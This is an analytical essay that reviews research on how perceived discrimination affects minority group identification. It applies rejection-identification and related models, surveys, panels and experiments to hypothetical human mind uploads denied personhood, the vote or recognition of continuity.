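Perceived discrimination and minority identification could also rise together because identifying with a minority leads people to perceive more discrimination. Crocker and Major suggested that people who identify strongly with a minority are more likely to blame prejudice for their setbacks. Such people tend to interpret events in terms of groups, and thinking about what their membership means may make them more politically aware. They may also be accurately reporting worse treatment. Jasinskaja-Lahti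 and colleagues cite 2010 work by Cheryl Kaiser and Clara Wilkins suggesting that majority members react more negatively to people who identify strongly with a minority.

If people who identify strongly with their group merely notice more prejudice, giving uploads the vote would do little to weaken their attachment to each other, because the refusal of personhood did not create it. If strong identifiers also attract worse treatment, uploads who showed even a mild attachment could meet more hostility and draw closer together, which would bring still more hostility. Branscombe and colleagues tested whether identification affects perceived prejudice and found almost no effect, but they surveyed each participant only once, so they could not establish which came first.

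An upload would notice that she can't vote even if she didn't identify strongly as an upload, so noticing is a weak explanation for the effects of the three refusals. How strongly she identifies as an upload might still influence whether she attributes being denied the vote to prejudice or to a reasonable worry about copying.

### Hiding the minority identity

Some people respond to a low-status identity by trying to get rid of it. Ellemers and colleagues expect this of people who feel little commitment to their group. Such people distance themselves from it, decline to help other members and, if they can, join a more attractive group or pass as members of it. If they cannot leave, some eventually come to believe they are inferior.

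Passing as a biological human would be fairly easy for an upload who worked by text or telephone, but much harder for one who had to produce a birth certificate. An upload who passed would have little reason to side with other uploads against biological humans. This might not last. Ellemers and colleagues suggest that constant threats to a group can turn indifferent members into committed ones, especially when the identity is hard to escape.

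### Insisting on the denied identity

Other people insist on the membership they are losing. Cheryan and Monin call the experience identity denial, and illustrate it with the figure skater Michelle Kwan, who was born and raised in California. When her fellow American Tara Lipinski beat her at the 1998 Winter Olympics, MSNBC's website ran the headline "American beats out Kwan". The headline implied that Kwan was not American, though it contained no insult or stereotype.

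Cheryan and Monin argue that people who value a membership will try to prove it when others question it. They may declare a stronger attachment to the group or behave more like its typical members. Behaviour is the better proof, because learning a country's customs takes time, whereas anyone can claim to love its flag. It may also be hard to feel proud of a group whose typical members have just denied that one belongs. The reaction should depend on how much the identity matters to the person. *I thought you were Japanese*, a study of people mistaken for another ethnicity, found a stronger reaction among those whose ethnicity was central to how they saw themselves.

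Trying to prove that they belong to a group can make people unkind. Ellemers and colleagues report that marginal members of a group may be especially critical of other marginal members, and that they disparage outsiders more when members of their own group can identify them. Joan might try to show how human she was by sneering at chatbots, or at uploads who had edited their memories. Much of this could be for show. Cheryan and Monin acknowledge that people may not bother to assert an identity in private.

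They also consider what would happen if people abandoned the identity that others denied them. This might protect their self-esteem, but it would complete their exclusion and make the denial self-fulfilling. If a government refused to treat uploads as human, the uploads could stop considering themselves human.

### Predictions for uploads

Each theory may be right about some people. The psychologist Magdalena Bobowik tested both rejection models on voluntary immigrants and refugees, and questions whether they are universal (University of the Basque Country, 2017). An upload might also change her response over time, first insisting that she is human, then giving up after years of failure.

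The theories apply least well to a refusal of continuity, where others deny that an upload is the same person as the original. The theories are about group membership, whereas Joan would lose her standing as a particular person. Reassertion carries over most easily, because she could try to use her memories to prove who she was.

The table applies each theory to Joan. Its entries are inferences from the theories and not findings.

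| Theory | Without legal personhood | Without the vote | Without recognition of continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-identification | She grows closer to other uploads and resents biological humans, especially if the law offers individuals no way out. | The same happens, but less strongly if she has other rights or considers the reason fair. | She turns to uploads in the same position, unless her family still accepts her and only the registrar does not. |
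| Rejection-disidentification | She stops counting herself as part of humanity, and her opinion of biological humans falls. | She stops regarding the country as hers and loses interest in its politics. | She withdraws from the surveyor's family and friends, especially if someone had promised her recognition. |
| Reverse causation | She notices the refusal in any case, but is readier to blame prejudice if she already identifies with uploads. | She sees an insult if she already identifies with uploads, and perhaps a sensible precaution if she does not. | She sees hostility in the registrar's decision if she already identifies with uploads, and perhaps only bureaucracy if she does not. |
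| Assimilation | She hides that she is an upload and has a biological human sign contracts for her. | She avoids campaigns for uploads, and applies for the vote alone if the law allows exceptions. | She takes a new name and never mentions the scan. |
| Reassertion | She argues that she is a human being and makes a point of living like one. | She follows elections closely and turns up at the polling station with her old registration card. | She tells family stories and offers memories that only the surveyor could have had. |

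## Surveys and panel studies of people who perceive discrimination

Most of the evidence on these theories comes from questionnaires. Researchers ask members of a minority how much discrimination they face and how attached they feel to the minority, then check whether the two are correlated. In a panel study, they ask the same people again months or years later, which gives some idea of whether the perceived discrimination or the attachment came first.

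### The 1999 survey

Branscombe and colleagues tested the rejection-identification model on 139 African Americans, whose average age was 22. About half were introductory psychology students who took part for course credit. The rest came from the Black Student Union, local churches and similar organisations, so many of them had already chosen to spend time with other Black people before the researchers asked how attached they felt to the group.

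Participants rated how much prejudice was to blame for each of the questionnaire's ten setbacks, from 0 to 100 percent. The average rating was 62 percent. Ratings were highest for an estate agent who showed them houses only in Black areas (82 percent) and lowest for a boss who told them they performed worse than their colleagues (47 percent). These ratings measured how much prejudice participants expected. Two other questions covered the past, asking whether participants felt like victims of society and felt deprived of opportunities because of their race. Further questions measured identification with African Americans and hostility towards Whites.

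Past discrimination had a correlation of 0.26 with identification, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in identification between participants. Expected prejudice had a correlation of only 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Both correlated much more strongly with hostility towards Whites, at 0.43. In the model, people turn to the minority because they expect prejudice to last. Expected prejudice is the measure closest to that expectation, so its weak correlation with identification is a problem for the model.

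The main analysis obscures this difference because it combines past discrimination and expected prejudice into a single factor, meant to represent a belief that prejudice is permanent and widespread. Branscombe and colleagues put this factor into a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. The researcher specifies which variables affect which, and a computer compares the correlations those effects would produce with the observed ones. The chi-squared statistic measures the mismatch, so a lower value is better. For the 130 participants in this analysis, it was 17.67 with 14 degrees of freedom, which is not a significant mismatch. A model with no relationships between the variables scored 265.46 with 28 degrees of freedom. Every predicted effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction, including the effect of perceived prejudice on identification.

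### Why one survey cannot settle cause and effect

A model can fit the data well and still be wrong about what causes what, because quite different models can imply nearly the same correlations. Branscombe and colleagues also tried a model in which unhappy people see more prejudice and become more hostile to Whites. That model fitted too (chi-squared of 0.55, 3 degrees of freedom), but they rejected it because its two effects, of −0.21 and −0.24, were not statistically significant. With only 130 people, though, effects of that size could be real and still not reach significance. They acknowledge that their design requires caution about causes.

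A third factor could also produce both answers. A student whose parents often talked about racism might grow up attached to other African Americans and alert to prejudice, without either causing the other. Recruiting from two groups could also create a correlation that exists in neither, if members of the Black Student Union scored higher than the psychology students on both measures.

A panel study can separate the two directions better. The usual method, called a cross-lagged model, predicts each person's answers in the second survey from her answers in the first:

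identification₂ = a × identification₁ + b × discrimination₁

discrimination₂ = c × discrimination₁ + d × identification₁

The coefficients a and c measure how stable the answers are. The rejection-identification model predicts that b is positive, meaning that if two people identify equally at first, the one who perceives more discrimination will later identify more. Crocker and Major's opposite account, which researchers call the identification-attribution model, predicts that d is positive, and both predictions could be true.

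### International students

The first uploads would have no established community, so international students are a closer match than African Americans. A Brazilian and a Korean at an American university may share no language, religion or ancestry, but both are foreigners there.

Schmitt, Spears and Branscombe (2003), in *Constructing a minority group identity out of shared rejection*, found that international students who perceived more prejudice identified more with other international students, but not with their home countries. This new identification offset some of the harm to their self-esteem. The study is the best evidence that rejection can help to create a group that barely existed before. But the finding is a correlation, and students who spent more time with other international students might have perceived more prejudice because they heard more stories about it. International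 students also differ from uploads in that they can usually go home.

Ramos, Cassidy and colleagues (2012), in *A longitudinal investigation of the rejection-identification hypothesis*, followed 113 international students for two years. They found that perceived discrimination led to identification with the minority, and not the reverse. They measured three dimensions of identification and found the effect only in the cognitive components, which concern how far people think of themselves as members of the group, not how warmly they feel towards it. If uploads reacted in the same way, being refused personhood might make Joan think of herself more as an upload without making her any fonder of the others.

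Of the panel studies, this one supports the rejection-identification model most clearly, but it is also the smallest. Small studies that find a significant effect often overestimate its size, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance.

### Panels of adolescents and mothers

Larger panels have given the model less support. Most follow teenagers, and they often measure several aspects of identity separately. Exploration means learning about one's ethnic group, and commitment means being clear about what belonging to it means. Centrality is how important the group is to a person's sense of self, and private regard is how positively the person feels about it.

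Gonzales-Backen, Meca and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the temporal order of ethnic identity and perceived discrimination*, followed 302 Hispanic immigrant adolescents in Miami and Los Angeles, who were 14 on average when the study began. Teenagers who had explored their ethnic identity more reported more discrimination a year later. This supported the identification-attribution model, in which stronger ethnic identity leads people to perceive more discrimination. Perhaps learning about the history of anti-Mexican laws, for example, helped them recognise slights they would once have missed. But those with a stronger sense of belonging reported less discrimination a year later, which the model does not predict. They may have found slights easier to dismiss, or had more Hispanic friends and met fewer hostile people.

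Fleischmann, Leszczensky and Pink (2019), in *Identity threat and identity multiplicity among minority youth*, surveyed adolescents from immigrant families at nine schools in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany. More than a thousand took part in each of three surveys, held nine months apart, and 38 percent of the pupils had Turkish roots. They rated the same four statements about Germany, their family's country of origin and their religion, such as whether each was dear to them. They also reported how often young people of German origin insulted them, talked badly about them or treated them unfairly because of where their families came from.

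Pupils who reported more discrimination were less attached to Germany nine months later. Each extra point on the four-point discrimination scale was associated with a drop of 0.07 points on the five-point attachment scale. Discrimination had no significant direct effect on attachment to the country of origin or to religion, and neither of those attachments predicted later reports of discrimination. These results give little support to the idea that discrimination strengthens minority identification, or that minority identification leads people to report more discrimination.

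Discrimination could have strengthened religious identification indirectly by weakening attachment to Germany, because pupils who were less attached to Germany later identified slightly more with their religion. This indirect effect was negligible, at about 0.004 points (−0.071 × −0.063), and fell just short of statistical significance. Weaker attachment to Germany predicted stronger religious identification among Christian and non-religious pupils but not among Muslims, whose religious identification may already have been too high to rise much. When Fleischmann and colleagues allowed the effects to differ between the two intervals, weaker attachment to Germany also predicted stronger attachment to the country of origin. But in that model discrimination also directly weakened attachment to the country of origin, which cancelled out the indirect effect.

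The Ingrian Finns similarly grew less attached to Finland without growing more attached to Russia. The pupils who felt more attached to Germany also tended to feel more attached to their family's country of origin, though the correlations were weak, between 0.10 and 0.17.

The same three researchers and Philipp Jugert also studied adolescents in Germany, grouping them by their combination of ethnic and national identification, such as strong ethnic and weak national. *Changes in Turkish- and Resettler-origin Adolescents’ Acculturation Profiles of Identification* (Jugert, Pink and colleagues, 2020) found that discrimination was related to the group a pupil was in at the start but not to later moves between groups. Discrimination might have shaped these identifications earlier in childhood, or some other factor might explain both. A single survey would have found the link at the start but could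 not have shown that discrimination was unrelated to later changes.

Teenagers are still working out who they are, whereas Joan would have had 71 years to do so. In a study of adults, *Trajectory Patterns of Ethnic–Racial Identity Among Immigrant Mothers*, Tse, Yan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 596 Mexican-born mothers in the United States three times. Women who felt like misfits at the start were more likely to belong to a group for whom being Mexican was already very important. Its importance then declined slightly in that group, while it rose among women who had started low. Feeling like a misfit was therefore associated with a strong minority identity but not with a growing one. It is also a looser measure than discrimination, since a woman can feel out of place even when people treat her well.

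### Changes within the same person

A cross-lagged model can make a lasting difference between people look like an effect. Suppose Ana always perceives a lot of discrimination and always feels strongly Mexican, while Ben always scores low on both. A single questionnaire measures identification imprecisely, so Ana's first identification score might happen to be too low. Her high discrimination score would then help predict her second identification score, because it indicates that she is someone who identifies strongly. Across many people like Ana and Ben, the estimate of b would be positive even though nobody had changed.

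Researchers can avoid this by comparing people with themselves. They subtract each person's average from that person's scores, then check whether people identify with their group more than usual after perceiving more discrimination than usual.

The psychologist Katharine Zeiders and her colleagues surveyed Mexican-origin adolescents every year for six years. As summarised in *Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect and Discrimination-Based Stress* (Gonçalves, Yu and colleagues, 2025), their results contradict the rejection-identification model. When discrimination against an adolescent rose, a year later they felt less positive about their ethnic group and less clear about what belonging to it meant to them.

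Gonçalves and colleagues looked at much shorter periods. They surveyed students at a mainly Black high school in Chicago every Friday for 16 weeks and analysed 771 responses from 133 of them. How upset a student was about discrimination predicted changes in how she felt about her ethnic group. The changes differed from student to student and were smaller among those who usually felt good about the group. The team left out 36 students because their feelings about the group hardly varied, so the results show that such changes happen to some people but not how common they are.

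Cheon and Yip (2019), in *Longitudinal Associations between Ethnic/Racial Identity and Discrimination among Asian and Latinx Adolescents*, followed 241 adolescents for three years and separated changes within each person from differences between people. Among the Latinx participants, more discrimination was followed by greater centrality, meaning that being Latinx became more important to them. Those with higher private regard, meaning they felt better about their group, later reported less discrimination. A single score for identification would have combined these two results.

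### Who does the discriminating

Rejection by classmates seems to damage people's feelings about their own minority. Del Toro, Hughes and Way (2021), in *Inter-Relations Between Ethnic-Racial Discrimination and Ethnic-Racial Identity*, followed 387 children from the age of 11 or 12. Those who met more discrimination from their peers had lower commitment to their ethnic-racial identity a year later, and lower private regard, meaning they felt less positive about their group. Discrimination by adults outside school did not have this effect. Discrimination from either source was related, in both directions, to how much the children explored their identity.

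Karataş, Vietze and colleagues (2026), in *The costs of peer ethnic discrimination*, found something similar when they surveyed 280 minority adolescents in Italy three times. They asked about negative feelings towards one's own group, whereas most earlier studies had asked about positive ones. Discrimination by peers predicted more negative feelings, which in turn predicted more discrimination. A girl whose classmates mock her for being Moroccan may come to dislike being Moroccan, and then be more vulnerable to the next insult. Adolescents like her also tended to have a less coherent sense of who they were.

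The girl partly adopts her classmates' view of her. Neither rejection model predicts this, since under one she would turn to other Moroccans for comfort and under the other she would simply give up on Italy. Her reaction is closer to the sense of inferiority that Ellemers and colleagues expect in some people who cannot leave a low-status group. Peers may have this effect because children want their acceptance, which they rarely want from a stranger in a shop. Joan's own children might affect her in the same way. If they told her she was not their mother, she might begin to hate being an upload, but if a registrar told her so, she might only be annoyed.

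People may also react differently to prejudice against their group as a whole than to prejudice against them personally. Cadiz, Santos and Tibbe (2023), in *A Longitudinal Mediation Analysis of the Interrelations among Exclusionary Immigration Policy*, describe a survey of Latinx early adolescents by Brian Armenta and Jennifer Hunt, in which perceiving discrimination against Latinx people in general was associated with a stronger ethnic identity, while experiencing it personally was associated with a weaker one. But in another study they cite, students who personally experienced discrimination in their first year at college had a stronger ethnic identity later. The distinction might still explain why a hostile law could affect ethnic identity in the opposite way from a classmate's hostility.

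### People whom immigration law excludes

Arizona's 2010 law SB 1070 made local police check the immigration status of people they had stopped or arrested, particularly those they suspected of being in the country illegally. It also banned people from looking for work in public places without proof of legal residence. Cadiz and colleagues studied 891 Latinx pupils at a middle school in the state. In October 2011 they asked the pupils to rate from 1 to 9 how much the law affected them, their families, their friends and their community. They measured the pupils' ethnic identity then and again seven months later.

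They had expected pupils who felt more affected to think less of their ethnic group, but those pupils thought more of it. Each extra point on the scale was associated with private regard 0.03 points higher in May, after allowing for the pupils' earlier answers. Someone who felt very affected would score about a quarter of a point higher than someone who didn't feel affected at all. The law had no significant effect on how central ethnicity was to the pupils' sense of self, or on how they thought other people saw their group.

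This supports the rejection-identification model, though only for warmth towards the group. In Ramos and colleagues' panel, discrimination affected people's awareness of membership instead, so the two studies don't confirm the same effect. Average private regard also fell slightly over the seven months, so the pupils who felt affected may have kept their good opinion of the group while others lost a little of theirs. Between 28 and 38 percent of the answers to each measure were missing, and the researchers estimated them statistically. Everyone in the study lived in Arizona, so there was no comparison with similar pupils in a state without such a law.

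Few of these children had lost any legal standing of their own. About 86 percent were born in the United States and so were almost certainly citizens, although the law might have threatened their parents. An upload without legal personhood would be more like the 140 adults in *Ethnic discrimination, cultural identification, and well-being among undocumented Hispanic immigrants* (Watkins, Cobb and colleagues, 2024), who had no legal status. The researchers surveyed them in the South-Central United States at the height of Donald Trump's 2015 presidential campaign. Those who perceived more discrimination identified less with both the United States and their own ethnic group.

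Watkins and colleagues call this dual disidentification, and neither rejection model predicts the weaker attachment to the minority. One possible reason is that people who could be deported avoid Hispanic neighbourhoods and events for fear that immigration officers will go there. Uploads who could be switched off might have a similar reason to avoid each other. People with a weaker ethnic identity were also flourishing less.

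The survey questioned participants only once, a common weakness of such studies. All of them were undocumented, so the results show what correlated with perceiving more discrimination among people without legal status, not how lacking that status affected them. But the results do show that a shared legal exclusion need not draw people together. An upload who belonged to no group might be lonely, but she would be unlikely to join a movement against biological humans.

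### How often the effect appears and how large it is

Surveys that question people once often find that those who perceive more discrimination identify more strongly with their minority group. Branscombe and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this link among Jews, women, Hispanics and lesbians, and among students in unpopular groups such as punks. It also appears among disabled people, who are an interesting case for uploads because many joined the minority as adults. *Consequences of Perceived Personal and Group Discrimination*, about people with hearing and visual impairments, cites a study in which those who perceived more stigma identified more with other disabled people and took more pride in being disabled.

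Reviewers disagree about how strong the evidence is. *Do Members of Disadvantaged Groups Explain Group Status With Group Stereotypes?* refers to a large body of research supporting the model, whereas *Consequences of Perceived Personal and Group Discrimination* also lists studies that gave it only partial support or none. A meta-analysis could help settle this, but the large ones focus on other outcomes. *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* covers well-being, and *Psychological correlates of perceived ethnic discrimination in Europe* (De Freitas, Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues, 2018) combines 121 results on mental health and adjustment. There seems to be no comparable pooled estimate for identification.

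The panels are a better test than the single surveys, and their results are much less consistent.

| Panel | Participants | What discrimination predicted | What identity predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues | 113 international students | Stronger identification, in its cognitive components | No effect on discrimination |
| Gonzales-Backen and colleagues | 302 Hispanic immigrant adolescents | No support for stronger identification | More discrimination after exploration, less after belonging |
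| Fleischmann and colleagues | Over 1,000 minority adolescents in Germany | Weaker national identification, no direct effect on minority identification | No effect on discrimination |
| Cheon and Yip | 241 Asian and Latinx adolescents | Greater centrality among Latinx participants | Less discrimination after higher private regard, among Latinx participants |
| Del Toro and colleagues | 387 early adolescents | Lower commitment and private regard, if peers were responsible | A link between exploration and discrimination |
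| Cadiz and colleagues | 891 Latinx pupils in Arizona | Slightly higher private regard | Not tested |
| Karataş and colleagues | 280 minority adolescents in Italy | More negative feelings about the group | More discrimination after negative feelings |

Three of the seven panels found that discrimination strengthened some part of minority identity. Two found no direct strengthening, and the other two found that discrimination by peers made people feel worse about their group. Rising discrimination had the same effect in Zeiders's study. This count is crude because the studies measured different things in different groups. But discrimination seems more likely to make people think about their membership in a group than to make them fonder of it, and only the Arizona study found warmer feelings.

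The effects are also small where the researchers give enough detail to judge. In Arizona, pupils who felt one standard deviation more affected by the law than average later had private regard about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. In Germany, the same difference in perceived discrimination went with a fall in national identification of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Such effects might add up over many years, or they might fade as people got used to their position. Panels lasting two or three years are too short to show which happens.

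Small effects in these studies don't rule out a large effect of the three refusals. The German pupils reported little discrimination, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 4, so the researchers could only compare pupils who met a little with those who met somewhat more. All of the pupils could own property and sue someone who stole it. A law that denied personhood to every upload would be far more severe than any difference in treatment within these samples, and its effect might not be proportional to the effects found in them.

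## Experiments that make people feel rejected

Experiments can show more clearly than surveys whether discrimination changes how people identify. Researchers randomly divide members of a minority into two groups, lead one group to feel more rejected than the other, and then ask everyone how attached they are to the minority. With enough participants, the groups should differ only in what the researchers did to them. Ethics committees would not let researchers take away anyone's vote, so they use milder methods, such as news articles, awkward questions and predictions about the future.

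### People with body piercings

In *Rebels with a Cause*, Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues (2001) changed how much discrimination people with body piercings expected from mainstream society. Those who expected more discrimination identified more strongly with other people who had piercings. This directly supports the rejection-identification model where the 1999 survey was weakest, on the effect of expected prejudice.

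People with piercings are an unusual minority, though, because they chose to join it and most can leave by taking out the jewellery. Ellemers's laboratory work suggests that people identify less with a low-status group when they can easily leave it, yet these participants moved closer to theirs. Perhaps many of them had already wanted to look different. In a separate survey of people with piercings, Jetten and colleagues found that those who perceived more discrimination identified more with the group, and that those who identified more also tried harder to set the group apart from the mainstream. People who want to be different may take disapproval as a sign that they have succeeded.

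Many uploads would also have chosen to become uploads. But Joan had herself scanned so she could go on being a wife and mother, and she would take disapproval as a sign that the scan had failed.

### Wanting distance from the majority

Ramos, Jetten and colleagues (2013), in *Minority goals for interaction with the majority*, tested whether wanting distance from the majority explains who turns to their minority group. They first surveyed Chinese immigrants in Australia and rural migrant workers' children in a Chinese city. In experiments with Romanian immigrants in France and Polish immigrants in Scotland, they then led some participants to perceive more discrimination against their group than others did. Those led to perceive more discrimination identified more strongly with their minority group, but only if they were inclined to keep their distance from the majority.

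In France and Scotland, the researchers manipulated the discrimination but not the wish for distance. Romanians who want little to do with French people probably differ from other Romanians in several ways, such as having more Romanian friends to turn to. In the fourth study, the researchers manipulated both discrimination and goals among international students in Australia. The result was the same, which makes it more likely that the goal itself matters.

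If uploads respond similarly, the three refusals would unite mainly those who already wanted to live apart, such as people who had themselves scanned to escape human limits. An upload who wanted her old life back might feel no closer to other uploads. But years of refusals might change her goals, and an experiment that gives students a goal for one session can't show how people develop such goals over a decade.

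It may also matter whether uploads consider a refusal fair. In *How the disadvantaged appraise group-based exclusion*, Jetten, Iyer and colleagues (2013) point out that researchers have mostly studied discrimination that its targets consider illegitimate, although people accept many kinds of unequal treatment. In *Rebels without a cause* (2013), which Nguyen and colleagues cite among the experimental evidence, Jetten, Schmitt and Branscombe concluded that discrimination that people see as legitimate weakens their commitment to their group. If uploads regarded a voting ban as a sensible precaution against copying, the ban could leave them less united than before.

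### Reminders of discrimination during the pandemic

Nguyen and colleagues tested both rejection models together in a study of Asian Americans. In July 2020, they randomly assigned 255 people to read one of three invented news articles about the pandemic. One described racial discrimination against Asians, another health discrimination against Black people, and the third was about climate change. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how strongly they identified as Asian and as American, and how much Covid-related discrimination they had personally experienced.

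Among participants who read about discrimination against Asians, American identification was 0.54 points lower for each extra point of personal discrimination. Among those who read either of the other articles, the difference was 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero. One of those articles was about Black people, so learning that another minority was suffering was apparently not enough to weaken participants' tie to the country.

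Many of these participants were immigrants, the group for whom Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues had devised the rejection-disidentification model. The second experiment, in January 2022, therefore included only people born in the United States, 235 in total. They read either the article about Asians or a control article. Again, personal discrimination was associated with weaker American identification only among those who read the article about Asians. The paper reports a drop of 0.45 points, but it gives the same figure, with the same standard error and confidence interval, for a different outcome, participants' sense of control over their lives. Its other estimates imply a drop of about 0.3 points.

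Neither experiment gave good evidence that the article made people feel more Asian. In the first, the relationship between discrimination and Asian identification varied slightly with the article, but the overall statistical model was not significant. The second showed no sign of an effect, even when participants rated their attachment to a specific ethnic group, such as Koreans. The results support the rejection-disidentification model and count against the rejection-identification model, at least for this minority.

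The second experiment's support is less direct than it seems, because average American identification did not differ significantly between the two groups of readers. If the article weakened identification among people who had experienced a lot of discrimination but barely changed the average, it probably strengthened identification among people who had experienced little. Reading about attacks on others may have made them feel lucky. An upload whose family and neighbours accepted her might likewise feel more warmly towards them after reading about uploads elsewhere whom nobody accepted.

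Another weakness is that participants reported their own experiences after reading the article, which could have affected what they recalled. Nguyen and colleagues infer that it didn't, because the average report was about the same whichever article people had read. But the article could have led people who already felt less American to recall more incidents, and others to recall fewer, without changing the average. The researchers also left their prediction about personal experience out of the first experiment's preregistration, the public record of what they intended to test. They registered it for the second experiment, so the repeat result is more convincing than the original.

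Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Asian Americans may not have expected much support from their own group during the pandemic. They cite studies in which discrimination did more harm to people with a stronger ethnic identity, the opposite of what earlier research had found. They also suspect that the results apply mainly to groups whom other Americans regard as foreign. Biological humans might well see uploads as foreign too, even uploads who were born locally.

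### Having one's membership questioned

Two experiments by Cheryan and Monin at Stanford University came closer to rejecting people in person than an article about discrimination does. Before the experiments, the researchers had asked students how much they felt they belonged in America and how much other Americans thought they did. Asian American students felt they belonged about as much as White students did, but believed that other Americans disagreed. White students reported no such gap. An upload who is sure that she is Joan, but knows that the registrar isn't sure, would be in the same position as the Asian American students.

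The first experiment involved 20 Asian Americans and 26 White Americans. A White experimenter asked some of them "Do you speak English?" before handing them a questionnaire, and handed it to the rest without asking. Cheryan and Monin based the insult on real encounters. In one of their surveys, 34 percent of Asian American students said that strangers often took them for foreigners or non-native speakers, compared with 7 percent of White students. Bick (2026) reports in *Northwest Asian Weekly* that such encounters are still common.

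On the questionnaire, participants listed as many American television shows from the 1980s as they could remember while the experimenter discreetly timed them. Asian Americans who had heard the question spent an average of 3.1 minutes on their lists, compared with 1.3 minutes for those who had not. They also listed more shows, about 11 instead of 7, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. The question had no significant effect on White participants, presumably because they felt no need to prove they were American.

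The second experiment involved 43 Asian American students, all born in the United States. The experimenter told some of them, "Actually, you have to be an American to be in this study." These students later reported taking part in more American practices, such as playing American sports and having American friends, than students who weren't told this. The difference was about half a standard deviation after adjusting for answers the students had given at least a week earlier. Their pride in America didn't change, and neither did their Asian pride or practices.

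This pattern fits neither rejection model. The challenged students were also angrier and more offended than the others and liked the experimenter less, although their average ratings of anger and offence were below the middle of the scale. It seems people can resent someone who denies their identity while trying harder to demonstrate that identity.

These experiments are small, and their results are inconsistent. The questions about practices and pride showed an effect in the second experiment but not in the first. The task of listing television shows, this time from the 1990s, showed no effect in the second. Cheryan and Monin suggest that the unsuccessful measures came too late, after the insult had worn off or participants had already proved themselves. That is plausible, but it would mean that the effect lasts only minutes or that answering a single questionnaire is enough to end it.

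The students could also correct the mistake. They all told the experimenter that they were American, and the experimenter then let them in. But Joan's death certificate would still be valid no matter how many memories she offered the registrar. The experiments show how people first respond to a denial they can correct, but not how long they keep trying when it never works.

The law may also change how people interpret a question like this. Albuja et al. (2019) found that anti-immigration policies were associated with people attributing questions about their identity to prejudice. If a bank clerk asked Joan whether she was really the surveyor, she might take it as mere caution in a country that recognised continuity, but as an accusation in one that refused to.

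### Hostile speech by politicians

Politicians may insult uploads long before they pass a law about them. *Politicians’ trash-talk about immigration means that Latinos become less politically trusting* (Pérez, 2015) describes an experiment on how such insults affect a minority. The experiment was part of an online survey of 1,203 Latino adults, according to Vanderbilt University's *Harsh immigration rhetoric pushes Latinos away* (2016). Participants first reported how important being Latino was to their sense of who they were. Later, one randomly chosen group read a statement in which an unnamed member of Congress raised the issue of illegal immigration. Another group read a version that added negative allegations about illegal immigrants, and a control group read nothing.

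Strong and weak identifiers reacted differently only to the version with the allegations. Strong identifiers became more supportive of policies that favoured Latinos. For example, they agreed more that Latinos should always vote for Latino candidates. They also favoured Latinos over other groups more, while weak identifiers did so less. Among readers of the allegations, the estimated chance of trusting the government "most of the time" was 18 percent for strong identifiers and 26 percent for weak ones. The other two groups showed no reliable gap.

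Pérez measured how strongly people identified with their minority before they read the statement, and measured their political opinions afterwards. The experiment shows that insults make an existing identity matter more to people's political opinions. It can't test whether insults also strengthen that identity, although Vanderbilt University says the result shows that hostile rhetoric makes people identify more with their minority.

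Even so, the split is informative. An average across all Latinos would have hidden much of it, because the two kinds of people moved in opposite directions. Insults could divide uploads in the same way, with committed ones drawing closer to the group and the rest avoiding attention. The form of the criticism also seems to matter, since just raising the issue of immigration had no such effect. A legislator who explained why copies might need a limit on their votes could provoke a weaker reaction than one who called uploads fakes.

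In this experiment, strong identifiers came to favour their own group more without becoming more hostile to White or Black Americans. The reactions were mostly strongest among immigrants, weaker among their children and absent among later generations. In a related article, Pérez notes that the increase in favouring Latinos was much the same among those not registered to vote. But some of those people could have registered, so they are an imperfect guide to how people legally barred from voting would react.

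### Whether people can move closer to the majority

People who perceive more discrimination sometimes identify more strongly with the majority. Ibasco, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *When experiencing discrimination predicts greater outgroup affiliation*, surveyed immigrants from mainland China living in Singapore. Those who perceived more discrimination online identified more strongly with other mainland Chinese, as the rejection-identification model predicts. They also identified more strongly with Singaporeans, the reverse of what the rejection-disidentification model predicts. Those who identified more strongly with either group had more favourable attitudes towards Singaporeans.

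The link between discrimination and identifying with Singaporeans was stronger among immigrants who perceived more "intergroup mobility", or opportunities to form relationships with members of the dominant group. People who think they can still make friends with the majority may respond to hostility by trying harder, much as the Stanford students did. But this was a survey, not an experiment, and the link has an obvious alternative explanation. Immigrants who spend a lot of time on Singaporean websites will probably both feel more Singaporean and see more insults.

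Uploads could have mobility in this sense without leaving the minority, since they could still have biological friends, colleagues and spouses. If relationships are what matter, a country that denied uploads the vote might keep much of their goodwill as long as it let them work and live among everyone else, but a law that voided their marriages would do more damage than lawmakers expected.

A route out of the minority might instead make people care less about those they leave behind. *I Want, Therefore I Am* (2017) reports that merely anticipating upward mobility reduces people's concern for their disadvantaged group. Uploads waiting to take a personhood test like Hubbard's might therefore care less about other uploads. Bourguignon, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2015) found in *When does it hurt?* that how easily people can move between groups also affects how discrimination relates to self-esteem.

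### From a few minutes to a permanent status

Even when carefully randomised, these experiments make only a slight change to participants' experience of rejection. People in the control groups have usually faced discrimination all their lives, so the experiments compare people who have just been reminded of it with people who haven't. In both pandemic experiments, Asian identification already averaged more than 5 on the 7-point scale. Years of discrimination could have raised it to that level, leaving little room for a news article to raise it further. Joan would have been a full member of society until the day of her scan, so experiments on people long used to rejection may be weak evidence of how she would react to it for the first time.

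The experiments are also too small to rule out modest effects. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the smallest effect their second experiment could reliably detect, which is equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between its two groups. In the panel of Latinx pupils in Arizona, the effect on warmth towards the group was only about a quarter of that size. An effect that small among Asian Americans could have gone undetected.

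A greater difficulty is that experimenters can change how much prejudice participants expect, as they did with the people with piercings, but can't make them live with it over time. At least for mental health, Guerra et al. (2026) note that pervasive discrimination does more harm than a single event. But researchers can't estimate the effect of a lifetime of insults by multiplying the effect of one, because people may get used to them or reach a point where one more has a much larger effect.

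People rejected in a laboratory also have few ways to respond. *Vicarious Group-Based Rejection* describes an experiment in which 97 Dutch students sat in separate cubicles, sorted into political groups by a short test. Some learned that other participants no longer wanted to play an online game with them, while others learned that this had happened to members of their own group or another group. The researchers studied humiliation, powerlessness and anger, which can appear within minutes. Turning to one's own group takes longer, because it involves finding other members, making friends with them and perhaps founding an organisation. Students alone in cubicles can only choose a higher number on a scale, so experiments may miss much of what rejected people would eventually do together.

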